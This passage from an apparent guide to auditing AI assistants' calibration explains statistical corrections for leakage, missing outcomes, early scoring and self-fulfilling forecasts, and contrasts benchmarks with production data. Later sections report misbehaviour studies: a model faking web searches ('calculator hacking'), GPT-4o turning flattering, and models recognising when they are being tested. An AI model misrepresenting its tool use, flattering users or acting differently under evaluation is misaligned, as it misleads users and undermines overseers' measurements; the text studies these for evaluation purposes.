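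The market price used for comparison has to come from just before the claim, since a later one may reflect news that the assistant couldn't have had. An assistant with web search may also have looked up the price and repeated it. Its users still got a good forecast, but matching the market would then be little evidence of the assistant's own judgment. Some claims, such as those about one traveller's passport, have no market to compare against.

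Another model can also supply a baseline for private claims. When the extractor creates a claim record, it can ask a second model for a probability and store the answer until the outcome is known. The auditor then subtracts one model's squared error from the other's on each claim and averages the differences, which removes most of the effect of some claims being harder than others. In Li and colleagues' results, Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with widely overlapping intervals. But the paired difference of 0.009 on the same questions had an interval from 0.001 to 0.017, so the newer model was probably slightly worse. Their bootstrap treated each market as independent, but an audit should resample whole events here too. *evalci*, a 2026 software library, computes paired and clustered intervals.

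The second model needs to answer at the time of the claim, because the training data of a later model may include the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models kept this advantage even when their written reasoning appeared to follow an instruction to ignore later events. Date-limited web searches also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic.

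Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort the comparison. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes leaked knowledge as moving a forecast part of the way towards the truth. If it moves the forecast halfway, the error halves and the squared error falls by three quarters. For an event that happened, a forecast that would have been 60% without the leak becomes 80%, and its squared error drops from 0.16 to 0.04.

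The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended, but it can indicate leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions settled after the models' cutoffs, and four still appeared to have leaked. Models have more information about the period close to their cutoff, so they do better on questions settled soon after it, even without having seen the answers. An auditor who forgot to store a second model's forecasts can still compare the assistant with a model whose training ended before the claims were made, with web search turned off. That model will be older and less well informed than the assistant, so the assistant will beat it more easily.

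## Correcting for claims missing from the sample

In the invented log used earlier, the assistant made 20,000 claims with a stated confidence, and the auditor scored about 1,000 of them. Whether a claim gets scored depends on who asked, what they asked and sometimes the outcome. Calibration figures are biased if, at the same stated probability, the missing claims come true more or less often than the scored ones. If claims went missing purely by chance, the figures would only be less precise.

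### Who asks, and about what

Some people never appear in the log because they opted out or use a product that the audit doesn't cover. Donated logs come from an even narrower group. In Cheng and colleagues' donation study, 932 people began the screening survey. Of these, 139 qualified because they used an assistant enough and for sufficiently personal purposes, and 52 finished. Stigma about using AI also discourages people from sharing their conversations.

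Users missing from the log probably ask different questions from those in it. In the ThoughtTrace data, men and people under 35 were more likely than others to ask for a verdict or a decision. Nobody can say in advance whether the missing users' absence makes an assistant look better or worse calibrated. A developer whose terms allow it can compare the topics and confidence levels in opted-out users' conversations with those in the log. An outside auditor can compare heavy users with light ones, or repeat the analysis weighting each user equally. When Cheng and colleagues reweighted WildChat this way, the increase in requests for verdicts and predictions was no longer statistically significant.

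People also rarely ask about things they consider certain, which lowers discrimination, as it did in the intelligence reports. This matters when an auditor compares two assistants whose users ask about different things, but not when the audit only describes what users read. The auditor can correct for the difference by calculating the result for each topic and averaging the topics with the same weights for both assistants.

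### When the assistant offers a probability

An assistant that replies "I can't predict that" makes no claim to score. If it declines the hard questions, its score will be better than if it had answered everything. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes the same problem with an image-recognition service whose free version refuses to label some pictures and whose paid version labels them all. A customer can estimate the paid version's accuracy from the free version only if refusals are partly random. If the free version always refuses a certain kind of picture, the paid version could label that kind arbitrarily badly without affecting any score the customer sees.

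The declined questions matter most when a developer changes how often the assistant declines. Suppose last year's version gave probabilities for 600 easy questions and had a Brier score of 0.15. This year's version scores 0.15 on 600 similar questions and 0.22 on 400 hard ones that the old version would have declined. Its overall score of 0.178 looks worse, even though the new version is just as good on the easy questions and does better on the hard ones than it would by always answering 50%. The auditor can check for this by running both versions on the same new prompts, before the outcomes are known, and later comparing their scores on the questions where both gave a probability.

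The extractor then misses some of the claims the assistant made. If someone resolves the missed claims in the hand-read sample used to measure the extractor's recall, they can also see which way these omissions bias the result.

### Claims that nobody can resolve

Auditors can resolve public events far more often than personal outcomes, and forecasts about the two may differ in quality. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for questions about external events. These forecasts were mostly human, but if an assistant is similarly optimistic about its users' plans, an audit of public events alone will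 miss that optimism.

Evidence about public events is also uneven. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports favour events that occurred and rarely mention uninteresting ones that did not. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims that a strike will take place, each at 60%, and 60 of the strikes happen, so the claims are calibrated. The resolver confirms all 60, but it can confirm only 20 of the 40 that did not happen and marks the rest "cannot be determined". The assistant then looks underconfident, because 60 of the 80 scored claims, or 75%, are true.

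Users' own reports tend to overrepresent failures, as in the coding sessions, but they can also underrepresent them, because people who got a bad forecast may stop using the assistant and never mention the outcome.

An auditor who knows nothing about the unresolved claims can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims at 80%, of which 600 resolve, and 75% of those, or 450, are true. If all 400 unresolved claims are false, the true rate is 45%. If they are all true, it is 85%. The stated 80% lies within that range, so the outcomes don't prove overconfidence. In general, if a share *u* of the claims is unresolved and a share *r* of the resolved ones is true, the rate for all the claims lies between

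*r*(1 − *u*) and *r*(1 − *u*) + *u*.

The width of the range is always *u*. With 75% of the resolved claims true, the auditor would have to resolve more than 800 of the 1,000 to rule out an overall rate of 80%, even before allowing for sampling error. For the assistant to be calibrated, 350 of the 400 unresolved claims, or 87.5%, would have to be true, and the auditor can also consider whether there is any reason to expect that.

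Even a few missing outcomes can matter. In a slightly larger set of 6,475 Manifold questions about users' own futures, Chen and colleagues found that 8% had ended without a yes or no answer. Among the rest, events happened 4.5 points less often than the last prices implied. That gap would grow to 7.9 points if every missing answer were no, and would reverse, with events happening 0.1 points more often than implied, if every one were yes. Events therefore happened less often than the prices implied unless nearly all the missing answers were yes, which is hard to believe.

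### Weighting the resolved claims

Inverse-probability weighting replaces the range with a single estimate by letting resolved claims stand in for similar unresolved ones. Each resolved claim gets a weight of one divided by the probability that a claim of its type resolves. The 1,000 claims in the example might divide like this:

| Type of claim | Claims | Resolved | True among the resolved | Weight |
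|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public events | 500 | 450 | 360 | 1.11 |
| Personal outcomes | 500 | 150 | 90 | 3.33 |

The weighted number of true claims is 400 for public events and 300 for personal outcomes, so the estimate is 70%. The unweighted estimate of 75% was higher because the sample included too few claims about personal outcomes, which came true less often.

This estimate assumes that, among claims of the same type, whether a claim is resolved does not depend on whether it came true. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Suppose instead that 400 of the 500 personal claims came true, but users reported 60% of the failures and only 22.5% of the successes. The auditor would receive 60 reports of failure and 90 of success, as in the table. The assistant would be perfectly calibrated at 80%, but the weighting would have moved the estimate away from that figure, from 75% to 70%.

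Weighting also requires every type of claim to have some chance of resolving, a condition statisticians call positivity. If no claims of a certain type resolve, there are none to give extra weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. When a type rarely resolves, a few claims with large weights can dominate the score. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, limit this by capping the weights, for example at 100, which makes the score less noisy but adds some bias.

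The weights are most reliable when the researchers selected the claims themselves. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting test based on simulated worlds, drew equal numbers of questions from different probability bands, although the candidate questions were unevenly spread across those bands. The researchers therefore knew how likely each question was to be chosen. On questions about the strategy game FreeCiv, bias accounted for 29% of the models' excess error before weighting and 21% after.

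An auditor can get similarly reliable weights by choosing some unresolved claims at random and working much harder to resolve them. In the example where users mostly reported failures, 310 of the 350 unresolved personal claims came true. An auditor who resolved a random 100 of them would find that about 89% came true, compared with 60% of the claims users reported unprompted, and would see that the reports were misleading.

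Such follow-ups can reach most people who have signed up for a study. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,302 people in the UK before and after a conversation with GPT-4o, and about 95% returned for another survey two to three weeks later. Ordinary users would probably respond less often, since they haven't signed up for a study.

### Scoring before the deadline

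Other claims are unresolved only because their deadline has not arrived. Suppose that on 1 January an assistant makes 1,000 claims, each giving a 30% chance that an event will happen by 31 December. The claims are calibrated, so 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 150 have happened. None of the other claims can resolve as false until the deadline, so an auditor who scores only the resolved claims in June will observe a frequency of 100%. When the year ends, 700 claims resolve as false and the observed frequency falls to 30%.

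The error is smaller, but harder to notice, when the audit also includes claims whose deadlines have passed. Suppose the assistant made another 1,000 calibrated claims at 30% with a deadline of 30 June, of which 300 are true and 700 false. Together with the 150 early successes, 450 of the 1,150 resolved claims are true, or 39%, so the assistant appears underconfident by nine points.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster, who looked calibrated only after every deadline had passed. In data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the observed frequency by 1.47 points. Lehmann also describes the US Geological Survey's 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, published in 2008. In 2019 a large earthquake struck an area where the forecast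 chance of one was below 10%. This doesn't yet show that the forecasts failed, because most of the other areas could still go without a large earthquake until the forecast period ends in 2038.

Researchers have made this mistake when building forecasting tests. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another had resolved early. A model with access to the test's compilation date could infer those answers without forecasting.

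The direction of the error depends on how the claim is worded. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. "Alice will win" can come true after the second game but can't be false until the third, and the reverse holds for "Bob will win". Similarly, the claim that a company will *not* go bankrupt this year can turn out false in March but can't be confirmed until the end of December, so early scoring makes such claims look overconfident. Claims about scheduled events, such as elections, don't have this problem because either outcome would be known on the same day.

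The auditor can check for early scoring by counting the scored claims whose deadlines fall after the audit date. The simplest remedy is to group claims into cohorts by deadline and score each cohort only after its deadline, with some extra time for late evidence. At the end of June, the auditor would score all the claims due by then and leave out the December claims, including the 150 already known to be true. The drawback is that the first audit will not cover long-range forecasts.

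Weighting by the probability of having resolved makes use of some of the recent claims. Suppose the assistant made 1,000 claims a year ago and another 1,000 six months ago, all giving a 30% chance that something would happen *within twelve months*. The claims are calibrated and the events evenly spread:

| What the auditor has seen | Claims | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in months 1–6 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
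| Event in months 7–12 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| No event in twelve months | 700 | 2 | 1,400 |

The auditor has followed all 2,000 claims for six months, so events in that period get a weight of 1. The auditor has followed only half the claims for a full year, so later events, and claims that went the full year without an event, get a weight of 2. The weighted frequency is 600 out of 2,000, or the correct 30%, whereas the unweighted frequency is 39%.

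This works only if the older and newer claims are alike, and a new version of the assistant could make them different. Kvamme and Borgan show that estimating the weights with a more flexible model can bring the bias back. If the model uses the date of each claim, it can distinguish recent claims, which had no chance of a full year's follow-up, from older ones, which were certain to get it. All the weights then approach 1, which is equivalent to not weighting. They propose scoring only the cases followed for the whole period, which is the cohort rule. An auditor should use that rule for the main result.

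Neither method works for the 1,000 claims all made on 1 January, because none of them could have turned out false by the end of June. The auditor could assume that the 150 events so far are half the final total, and estimate 300. But if they are only 40% of it, the right estimate is 375, and the data so far don't show which assumption is correct.

### Conversations that users flagged

Developers sometimes select failures on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measured whether Astra's answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that it expects these error rates to be much higher than those in production.

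In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 claims with 90% confidence, and 900 are true. Users flag 30 of the 100 false claims and, by mistake, 9 of the true ones. Only 9 of the 39 flagged claims (23%) are true, so an auditor who scores only flagged claims would find a perfectly calibrated assistant overconfident by 67 points. To correct this with weights, the auditor would have to know how often users flag true claims and how often they flag false ones, which requires checking a random sample of the unflagged claims.

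Flagged conversations are still useful for finding errors and for comparing models on difficult prompts, but the comparison can favour the newer model. If most of the flagged answers came from the older model, the prompts are mostly ones it got wrong. A new model that is equally accurate overall but makes different mistakes will do better on them. Flagged conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice.

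The same bias affects any review that starts with a bad outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a supermarket where nobody questions the strawberry forecast as long as customers are happy. Sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to cause the bias. Every false claim made at 90% looks overconfident on its own, so an auditor can't measure calibration from the failures alone.

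### Claims that change their own outcome

A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet can make that outcome less likely, because drivers then switch to that road.

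Assistants probably affect many personal outcomes in this way. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who chatted about hobbies.

Self-fulfilling claims make an assistant look better calibrated than it is. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models them with a simple formula. If an event would have had probability *q* without the forecast, and the forecaster states *f*, the new probability is

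α*f* + (1 − α)*q*,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of passing an exam, the assistant says 80%, and the encouragement gives α a value of 0.5. The chance of passing rises to 60%. An audit of many such claims would find a gap of 20 points, although the original forecasts were off by 40.

Self-defeating claims can make good forecasts look bad. In another model from the same paper, forecasts close to 0% or 100% push the true probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. In that model, an event that had a 90% chance before the forecast has only a 64% chance after the forecaster says "90%".

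Calibration is weaker evidence of skill when forecasts affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a model predicts the world better, from steering, in which it changes the world to fit its predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes they influence.

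A forecast can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Suppose an assistant tells each of 1,000 people that a university has an 80% chance of rejecting them, and that the university would indeed reject 800 if they all applied. The forecast discourages 600 from applying. Many of the other 400 are confident for a good reason they didn't tell the assistant, such as a strong reference, and the university rejects 240 of the 400, or 60%. The assistant looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, although its forecast was right for all 1,000.

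If the auditor instead counts everyone who didn't get a place as a correct forecast, the assistant can look perfectly calibrated because it discouraged people from applying. Suppose the university would have rejected only half of the 1,000, and rejects 200 of the 400 who apply. Adding the 600 who didn't apply gives 800 of 1,000, exactly the 80% the assistant forecast.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a person's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a long-standing version in medicine, where only some patients receive the definitive test that shows whether a diagnosis was right. Weighting can't fix the problem here, because the log doesn't record the references that separate those who applied from those who didn't. When the decision-maker knows more than the data show, *Identification and Inference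 for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range instead of a single estimate. In the university example, the bounds for the whole group run from 24% to 84%.

Warnings cause a related problem when people act on them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If doctors arrange extra appointments for the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of them return, which makes the model's warnings look less accurate. Similarly, an assistant's warning that "you will probably miss the deadline" can prompt the user to start early and meet it.

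Recording the condition "if you apply" with the claim avoids some of these errors, provided the auditor also reports how many people did not apply. To measure the forecast's influence, a developer could withhold the probability from randomly chosen users and compare how many in each group apply and get in. Withholding it would be acceptable for some questions but not for a warning about a dangerous symptom.

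When nobody can observe an outcome, the auditor's last resort is to ask experts to estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to learn whether they would have recovered. An admissions officer could similarly estimate whether people who never applied would have been admitted, if the log contained enough information about them. The auditor should report these estimates separately from observed outcomes, because the estimates are also forecasts.

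## Comparing the result with benchmark calibration

Most published figures on the calibration of AI models come from static benchmarks, in which researchers ask a model a fixed set of questions outside real use. A developer's audit of its own usage log may give a very different result, even if both results are correct, because users ask different questions, in different ways.

### Calibration on exam-style questions

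In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can train on them. One question asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and another for the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The model has to choose one of four answers and give the probability that its choice is right. If it refuses, the researchers score the refusal as a random guess at 25%, so a model can't protect its score by declining hard questions.

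Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. None of the 15 models is still among the newest.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues read a lower Brier score as better calibration, but a model also lowers its score by getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. Varying its confidence from question to question improved on that by 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 with a constant probability. The volunteer actually scored 0.105. The Brier scores of Gemini and the volunteer are almost the same, but the volunteer's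 stated confidence contributed far more to the result.

Unlike a question about a visa, a question with four options also gives a model an obvious default of 25%. On questions whose answers they had no way of knowing, such as the one about the kiosk, the stronger models tended to give a probability of 25% but were right far more often than one time in four.

The layout of the prompt also affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own. They also found that, on exam questions, training six open models to act as assistants raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities by 13.1 points on average. Adding the chat format, which marks each turn as the user's or the model's, raised it by another 2.7.

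When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the chat format had larger and less consistent effects. It raised the ECE of the trained Llama 3.1 70B from 21 to 41 points but lowered that of the 8B version from 65 to 51. These figures cover all four options for each question, including those the model would have rejected. Benchmark results obtained without the chat format may therefore be a poor guide to the calibration of the product people use.

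### Forecasting benchmarks

Forecasting benchmarks are closer to an audit because their questions concern events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

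In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led the best AI by 0.017 on the adjusted Brier score. The institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026, but by July, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters had last forecast for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for questions they never saw.

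Metaculus avoids that problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. On questions of this kind, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

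These benchmarks mainly rank systems by accuracy, so a system can rise in the rankings through better discrimination while its calibration stays the same. They also give the systems a lot of help. Metaculus gave its own bots the background to each question, the exact criteria for settling it, a summary of the news and the date. It also prompted them to consider the status quo and describe a scenario for each outcome before giving a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gave every model the same news reports and market prices so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison.

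Market prices are especially helpful. ForecastBench supplies them for its market questions, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten the price it received. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's Brier score on these questions at 0.059 in the spring, against 0.039 for superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison. Li and colleagues gave models only the text of each prediction-market question, and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, not far below the 0.216 they would have scored by always stating the base rate. The two tests used different questions and models, so the extra information can't account for the whole gap. But someone who asks an assistant about an election rarely pastes in the market price,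 and the assistant may not look it up.

Specialised forecasting systems also do more work than an assistant usually does for one sentence of a reply. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the company FutureSearch had its system estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind such systems. He also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Many forecasts that assistants make about users' lives are conditional.

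All these tests fix the question and the answer format in advance and require the model to give a number. When the traveller asked about a visa and a leaving card in the same message, the assistant could decide whether to offer a probability, and nobody had specified what would count as arriving in time.

### Two error rates for GPT-5

Developers have published a few measurements closer to everyday use, though these concern facts, not forecasts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a model with web access as a grader to find major and minor errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. People independently checked claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed.

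If so, the claims in that check were not typical of GPT-5's answers. If most of the disagreements were errors that only the grader found, it must have marked more than 12.5% of the checked claims as wrong. A chart from OpenAI shows that it marked only 4.5% as wrong in the answers of gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it replies. The check may have included answers from older models, for which the rate was nearly 13%. Either way, the 75% can't be used to calculate a margin of error for the 4.5%.

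SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of them correctly and 40% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. Several things differ between this error rate and the one it is being compared with, so the ninefold gap does not show that the benchmark exaggerates errors.

The largest difference may be the unit counted. SimpleQA counts one answer per question, while the production figure counts every claim in a reply, including easy ones made in passing. The replies contained 7.2 correct claims on average, which implies about 0.34 incorrect ones. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of replies would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in replies on difficult subjects. OpenAI also found that 4.8% of replies contained at least one *major* error. The error rate per reply could therefore be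 4.8% or several times that, depending on whether minor errors count.

Browsing also helped in production. To isolate its effect, OpenAI ran open-ended prompts from two public tests with and without web access and counted errors in the same way. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as the older model o3. Browsing therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage over o3, but this comparison doesn't show how much browsing lowered the 4.5% in production.

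The rest of the gap presumably comes from SimpleQA's harder questions. No model OpenAI listed got more than 55% of them right, whereas ChatGPT's users ask plenty of easy questions.

Neither figure measures calibration, because neither includes the model's stated confidence. A model that is wrong 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, while a model that is wrong 4.5% of the time is overconfident by 4.5 points if it states every answer as certain.

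The newer figures mostly compare one model with another. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for errors. A reduction by half could be from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. These comparisons also don't measure whether the model became less sure of the claims it still got wrong.

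### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has also tried to forecast how a model will behave in production before releasing it. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and invented tool results. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind as the forecast. After the release, the same graders measured the real rates.

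The study covers about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe only part of the traffic, perhaps not the part where people do their most demanding work.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

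One alternative to the simulation was a set of challenging prompts, which OpenAI builds from conversations that earlier models handled badly. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). In three of the six cases they missed, the challenging prompts showed no change because no model produced any extremist content in response to them. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

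The other baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as it was for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, because the baseline was nearly right in those cases and the simulation added errors of its own.

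The largest miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in production, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the biggest errors. If it had been simulated perfectly, the worst miss would have been by a factor of about 2.5.

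Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. These forecasts missed the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a respectable result, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involved much older models.

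All of these are an evaluator's forecasts about rates of behaviour. Nobody scored the probabilities that the assistant gave to users. The closest category is "conceals uncertainty", in which a reply presents uncertain information as certain. Graders found this in 247 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, and the forecast was 339. This low rate doesn't show good calibration, because an assistant whose 90% claims come true only 70% of the time is overconfident even if it hides none of the doubt that appears in its reasoning.

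An auditor could still use most of the procedure. Before a new model's release, the auditor could replay recent conversations with it to see what probabilities it gives in answer to real questions, then score those probabilities as the outcomes become known. The natural baseline would be the previous model's calibration, which might be hard to beat. Replaying some conversations with the model already in use would show how much error comes from the replay itself. OpenAI has continued to use production-like samples, and the GPT-5.5 system card includes estimates of disallowed content based on one, so the tools for replaying conversations already exist.

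### How the mix of questions changes the result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 90% to every answer. On easy questions it is right 90% of the time, and on hard ones 60%. A benchmark has equal numbers of both, but 90% of the questions that users ask are easy:

| | Benchmark | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 90% |
| Hard questions | 50% | 10% |
| Average stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
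| Answers that are right | 75% | 87% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 3 points |

The same model is overconfident by 15 points in one setting and by 3 in the other, although it would answer every question identically in both. The overall gap is the average of the gaps for each type of question, weighted by how common each type is. The lower figure doesn't help people who ask hard questions, because the assistant is still overconfident by 30 points on those.

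The calibration error can also change sign. If the assistant were right on 95% of the easy questions, it would be overconfident by 12.5 points on the benchmark and underconfident by 1.5 points in traffic. A developer that responded to the benchmark by lowering the assistant's stated confidence on all questions would make its calibration worse for most users.

The mix of topics can also affect the score. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sports questions. A benchmark split evenly between the two would give it a score of 0.164, but if nine in ten of users' questions were about sports, its score would be 0.197.

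### Conversations, tools and recognisable tests

Most benchmarks test a model on single questions, but users reply to the answers they get. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE separately at each turn of a conversation. After a small open model answered a factual question, they sent it a message meant to persuade it that it was wrong. On trivia questions, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 22 points on the first answer to 42 on the second. The model often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one without a matching drop in confidence. For Gemma 2 9B on another set of questions, however, the ECE stayed at about 48 points.

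*Not One Belief* reports a different pattern for Qwen2.5 7B. After one more message from the user, the ECE fell for stated confidence, rose for the likelihood of the answer's wording, and hardly changed for P(True). The two studies may be compatible. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it lowers its stated confidence during the conversation and its answers stay just as accurate, but worse calibrated if the user talks it out of correct answers. Which effect is larger in a usage log depends on how often users push back and how often they are right.

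Users can also improve the answers. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen kept 81 of its wrong answers to trivia questions when asked again. Repeating the questions further corrected only two of them, but when the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. A traveller who mentions that the consulate has already approved the visa gives the assistant evidence that no benchmark question would contain. All these experiments used small models and scripted messages, so they are better evidence of what can happen in a conversation than of how large the effect is in a current product.

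Access to tools changes what a question measures. For example, the question about the Harry Potter chapter tests a model's memory if it has no web access, and its ability to search if it does. A deployed assistant may search for only some questions, and its calibration can differ when it does, so an auditor should record whether it searched before each claim.

Developers also change the system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives with every conversation. In 2025 OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o's prompt while people were using the model, after it had become too flattering. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Prompt updates and changes in what users asked may both have contributed. A calibration score measured on launch day could likewise be out of date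 a month later, even though the model has the same name.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.38% of production conversations as tests, and nearly the same share of simulated deployments, which start from real messages.

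It isn't clear how much this matters for calibration. The study did not measure stated confidence, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one. But a model that has learned to give careful probabilities on exam questions might not do so when someone asks about a visa in passing, whether or not it recognises the exam as a test.

### A matched comparison

The easiest improvement is to reweight the benchmark so that its mix of questions matches the traffic. The auditor sorts both sets of questions by topic, horizon and difficulty, then weights each benchmark question by its category's share of the traffic divided by that category's share of the benchmark. In the example above, easy questions get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and hard ones get 0.2. The overconfidence measured on the benchmark then falls from 15 points to 3, the same as in traffic.

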